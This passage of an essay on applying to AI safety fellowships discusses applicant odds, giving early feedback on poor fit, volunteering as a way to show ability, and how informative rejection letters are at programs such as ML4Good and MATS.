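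An applicant replied to Pivotal that the alternative to applying is often another application with better odds. That other application may also teach the applicant more, since many fellowships send no feedback to people they reject early. The applicant also suspected that a few candidates have a very good chance and most have almost none, so the average of 3.5 percent would describe hardly anyone. Pivotal answered that the value people put on their time already accounts for most of this, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters far more than a few hours spent applying.

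Both sides have a point, but Pivotal's tie-breaking advice favors applying either way. If the calculator's result is against applying and that feels wrong, Pivotal advises people to trust their gut and apply. If the result favors applying and they feel unsure, it advises them to trust the numbers and apply. A program that wants many applicants has an interest in giving that advice.

Oliver Habryka's *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, originally an internal memo at his nonprofit, Lightcone, is about who may join communities such as LessWrong. He argues that when people who don't fit are told late, they lose time they could have spent elsewhere. More importantly, he argues, people who have invested heavily in a group before it rejects them can become its most determined enemies. This risk is smaller when a fellowship turns someone down after a form and a test, but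 it could apply to someone who has spent years in the field on short-term funding.

Critics doubted that anyone can spot a bad fit so early. Habryka replied that it is usually obvious. One commenter guessed that, among newcomers who don't post obviously poor material, at least 20 are a good fit for every one who isn't, and that early warning signs shift those odds by a factor of three at most. At those odds, a moderator who excluded everyone with a warning sign would remove about seven good members for each bad one. The figures are guesses, but the same arithmetic applies to any program that tries to identify hopeless candidates from little evidence. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months has much more evidence. If that mentor wouldn't recommend the fellow for a job, saying so at once could spare the fellow another year of applications.

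*Stop Applying And Get To Work* suggests a way to get better evidence. The applicant picks a risk to reduce, finds people already working on it, and offers them specific help for free. In a footnote, a contributor to the post recalls handing over an organization, Alignment Ecosystem Development, to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had already helped competently and has since improved it. A recruiter learns more from a few months of useful work than from an application form. Volunteering also doesn't take a position away from anyone else, although newcomers who need a lot of guidance use up the time of senior people, who are scarce.

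Some readers of the post had seen people pressured to quit jobs or degrees when their families depended on them. One commenter recommended having enough savings to last at least six months beyond the planned attempt, and thought recent graduates should first spend some time in an ordinary job. Others pointed out that many people can find four to eight hours a week alongside paid work. Alice could do this without losing her salary or her donations. Policy work is harder to start this way, because an inexperienced lobbyist without contacts can do real harm.

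Rejection letters could help people decide whether to try, continue or leave, but few contain the necessary information. In a collection of letters from more than 20 AI safety programs, almost all invited the recipient to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's introductory courses. When all rejected applicants get the same letter, someone who came 130th may give up too soon, while someone who came 2,000th may spend another year on applications.

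Some programs send more informative rejections. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are overqualified, who narrowly missed a place or who applied to the wrong track. It invites overqualified applicants to teach. The Lateral Workshop tells its top rejected applicants that they came close. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one applicant who reached the third round got long, personal feedback on a work test, much of it written with the help of language models.

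Detailed feedback takes staff time and can expose an employer to legal claims. A reviewer who explains exactly why someone failed can also sound too certain, since another reviewer might have accepted them. A rough rank avoids most of these problems. A program could tell applicants which tenth of the pool they were in, and how many earlier applicants from that tenth got in when they reapplied.
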